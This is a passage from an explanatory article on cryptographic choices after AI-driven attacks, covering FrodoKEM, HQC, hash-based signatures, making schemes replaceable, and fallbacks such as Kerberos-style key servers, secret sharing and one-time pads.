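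An internet packet holds about 1,400 bytes of data, so ML-KEM-512's public key fits in one packet, while FrodoKEM-640's takes seven and Classic McEliece's takes 187. Sending that many packets is a nuisance for a browser that opens dozens of connections a minute. A VPN may keep one connection open for hours, which helps explain why Mullvad can use such a large key.

FrodoKEM avoids the ring structure that Anthropic's algorithm exploits. The paper *FrodoKEM* (Longa, Bos and colleagues, 2026) recommends the scheme's two larger versions for most applications and accepts the smallest for short-term secrets. It also recommends pairing the scheme with a classical one for now, because lattice cryptography is still relatively young. NIST did not select FrodoKEM, but ISO included it in an international standard this year, and Germany's cybersecurity agency recommends the larger versions.

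CIRG thinks well of unstructured lattices, though one of its members, Chris Peikert, is on the FrodoKEM team. Other members helped design the structured standards, so the group has interests on both sides. FrodoKEM is a poor choice to pair with ML-KEM in a hybrid, because a general method for solving noisy equations would probably break both. The pair would mainly protect against attacks on ML-KEM's ring structure.

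**HQC** offers more diversity because it doesn't use lattices. NIST chose it as a backup for ML-KEM in March 2025 and expected to publish a draft standard within about a year, but the standard was still under development in October 2026. Bureaucracy Times adds that NIST has no current plans for another backup. HQC also has the kind of structure that worries people about ML-KEM, because it saves space by deriving most of its rows of numbers from a single row by shifting. No one has turned this structure into a serious attack, but by the reasoning that favours FrodoKEM over ML-KEM, it deserves a close look.

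The August attack on Classic McEliece does not affect HQC, and it was less damaging to Classic McEliece than AI Frontiers suggested. According to Ivezic, it distinguishes a real public key from random data, which the designers never claimed was impossible, but does not recover the private key. Making that distinction would take at least 2^114 operations and 13 exabytes of storage. The paper presenting the attack also proposes a way to decrypt messages, but part of it is unproven, and the paper describes the cost as "far beyond practical reach."

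SLH-DSA is a signature scheme that depends only on hash functions. In Cook's terms, it is public-key cryptography made almost entirely of muddle. NIST finalized a standard for it in August 2024. Its signatures take 7,856 to 49,856 bytes, compared with 2,420 to 4,627 for ML-DSA. The difference is trivial in a 100-megabyte software update, but it matters more for a browser, which may check several signatures each time it connects to a website.

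The NSA does not approve SLH-DSA for national security systems, although it allows other hash-based schemes for signing software and firmware. These schemes produce smaller signatures, but the signer must reliably track which one-time keys it has used, because using one twice can let an attacker forge signatures.

Eli Ben-Sasson, whose company StarkWare sells technology built on hash functions, also recommends using hash functions. In *Will AI really defeat cryptography?* (2026), he argues that they have fewer patterns than lattices and so should resist AI better. His argument is close to Cook's and has the same weakness, since AI found collisions in Waterfall and Blender this year. Hash-based signatures also don't solve key exchange.

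### Making schemes easy to replace

CIRG also advises designing systems so that engineers can replace a scheme quickly. This requires room for larger keys, a reliable way to update devices, and a protocol that lets both sides state which schemes they support. Ivezic suggests that organisations start by listing the mathematical family behind each of their key exchanges. A company with five suppliers may find that all five use module lattices.

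Flexibility also has risks. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick many browsers and servers into using 512-bit keys, which the software still supported because of US export rules from the 1990s. Engineers therefore need to remove old schemes as well as add new ones.

Matthew Green argued in July that this is a good time for AI to become good at code-breaking. His argument depends on schemes being easy to replace. HAWK is his best example, because its designers withdrew it before anyone had to remove it from a browser or a bank. Schemes that survive the same scrutiny earn some extra trust. Organisations are already paying to replace RSA and elliptic curves, so they can use what AI finds when choosing the successors.

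The argument works better for signatures than for key exchange. Few systems use ML-DSA yet, but ML-KEM is already in most browsers, and nobody can withdraw traffic that an eavesdropper has recorded. The AI results on elliptic curves came a few years too early, when much of the internet still relied on those curves.

### Managing without public-key encryption

If every practical public-key encryption scheme failed, people could still communicate securely, but they would have to trust more organisations. Giving every pair among a thousand people its own secret key would take 499,500 keys. A central server would reduce that to a thousand, one for each person.

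Schneier described this fallback in his 2018 essay. His first example is Kerberos, a login system from the 1980s. When Alice wants to talk to Bob, a server creates a new key and sends it to each of them, encrypted with the key that person already shares with the server. GSM mobile networks do something similar on a huge scale, using a secret stored in each SIM card. People could collect their first key in person, perhaps at the shop where they buy a phone, and the phone could help set up keys for their other devices.

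The server in such a system can read everything. Schneier's remedy is to have five servers each supply a piece of the key, so that a spy would need all five pieces. But then one broken server would stop Alice and Bob from talking. AI Frontiers suggests a system that needs only three of the five, using secret sharing. In the best-known version, the secret is the height where a curve crosses the vertical axis, and each server holds one point on the curve. Three points determine a parabola, but two are consistent with every possible secret.

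Even this system would be worse than what people have now. Two strangers using Signal today don't have to trust any provider with their messages. Under this system, three dishonest providers out of five could read the messages, and so could a government that controlled all three. AI Frontiers therefore recommends choosing providers in different countries. It also recommends that engineers build the system before anyone needs it, because a rushed version would probably have weaker privacy protections.

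Schneier also thinks forward secrecy would be weaker and much more complicated with symmetric encryption alone. Forward secrecy means that someone who steals a long-term key cannot use it to read old messages. Modern apps get it by using public-key methods to create temporary keys and then deleting them.

If symmetric encryption failed too, Cook thinks only the one-time pad would be left. Both sides share a random key as long as the message, use it once and then destroy it. No amount of mathematics or computing power can break this encryption, but somebody has to deliver the keys safely beforehand.
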